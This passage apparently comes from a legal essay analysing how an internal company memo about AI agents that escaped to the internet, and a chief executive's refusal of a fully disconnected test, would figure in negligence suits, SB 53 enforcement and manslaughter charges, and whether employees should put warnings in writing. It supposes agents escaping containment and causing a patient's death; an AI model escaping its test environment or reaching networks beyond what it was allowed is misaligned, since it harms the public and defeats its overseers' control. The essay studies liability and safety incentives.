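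| An alarm will alert an engineer if agents reach the internet | The company took a precaution | The managers thought another escape was possible |
| The security team asked for two more weeks to disconnect the computers completely, and the chief executive refused because of the launch date | Somebody raised a safer alternative, and the managers considered it | The chief executive put the launch ahead of a safer test |

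The patient's family sues for negligence and gets the memo in discovery, perhaps a year or more after filing. Under an influential test from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. If the memo estimated a 1% chance of an escape that would cause $500 million of harm, the expected harm was $5 million. If two weeks' delay would have cost $2 million, the company was negligent under this test. If the delay would have cost $20 million, the company passes, but a jury might be angry that it did the calculation at all. The refused request is also the family's best evidence for punitive damages.

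A regulator can demand the memo before anyone has sued, even if the escaped agents harmed nobody, and would compare it with what the company had told the public. If the company had promised in a published safety framework to run such tests only on disconnected computers, the memo would be strong evidence that it broke the promise, which could be a civil violation under a law like SB 53. If the framework had instead described a test with an alarm and an engineer on call, the memo would show that the company did what it said.

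A grand jury would be most interested in the chief executive's signature on the memo. On a hacking charge, the memo helps the defence, because the alarm and repairs it records suggest that the managers wanted to keep the agents inside. On a charge of reckless manslaughter, the signature is evidence that the chief executive knew of the risk. Prosecutors lacked such evidence in the case of the chatbot and the two medicines, where the managers said they had never opened the warning. They would still have to prove that going ahead was a gross departure from reasonable care, and the precautions are evidence that it was not. They would also have to prove that the escape caused the death, and the hospital's own mistakes might make that harder. A conviction would be much more likely if the memo had recorded the earlier escape and no precautions.

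### Whether to write the warning down

Employees who see how lawyers use a memo like this may decide to raise the next concern by phone. That is probably bad for the company. Suppose written warnings cut the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%, because more people read them and fix the problem. Suppose also that an accident costs the company $300 million if its files contain a written warning and $200 million if they don't. The expected cost is then $3 million with written warnings and $6 million without them.

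Written warnings may still increase the chief executive's own risk of prosecution. Suppose prosecutors would bring charges after 10% of accidents with a signed memo, but after only 1% of accidents without one. The chance that a test leads to charges is then 0.1% with written warnings and 0.03% without them. The company saves $3 million on average with the warnings, but its chief executive is more than three times as likely to face prosecution. All these numbers are invented. The company's interests conflict with a manager's whenever a written record increases the manager's risk of charges after an accident by a larger factor than it reduces the risk of the accident.

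Avoiding written records is also risky. A manager charged with criminal negligence gains little from having no record, because prosecutors don't have to prove that the manager noticed the risk, and a memo might have been the best evidence of the manager's precautions. A court may also penalize a company that lets messages disappear. In a 2023 civil trial between the game maker Epic and Google, the judge told jurors they could assume that chats Google had failed to keep would have hurt its case, and Google lost.

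The law protects some safety work from being used in court, but not warnings of this kind. In federal court, plaintiffs generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to give similar protection to a shipping company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have enough other reasons to carry them out.

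American hospitals have more protection, because a 2005 law keeps the reports they prepare for specialised patient safety organisations mostly out of civil suits. Prosecutors can use a report only if a judge has read it privately and found that it contains important evidence of a crime, and that they can't reasonably get that evidence elsewhere. Congress could create a similar rule for AI companies' reports of near-misses. Employees would then have less reason to keep quiet, but families who sue would lose some of their best evidence. Those families already have much less access to a developer's servers than a patient has to a hospital's medical records.
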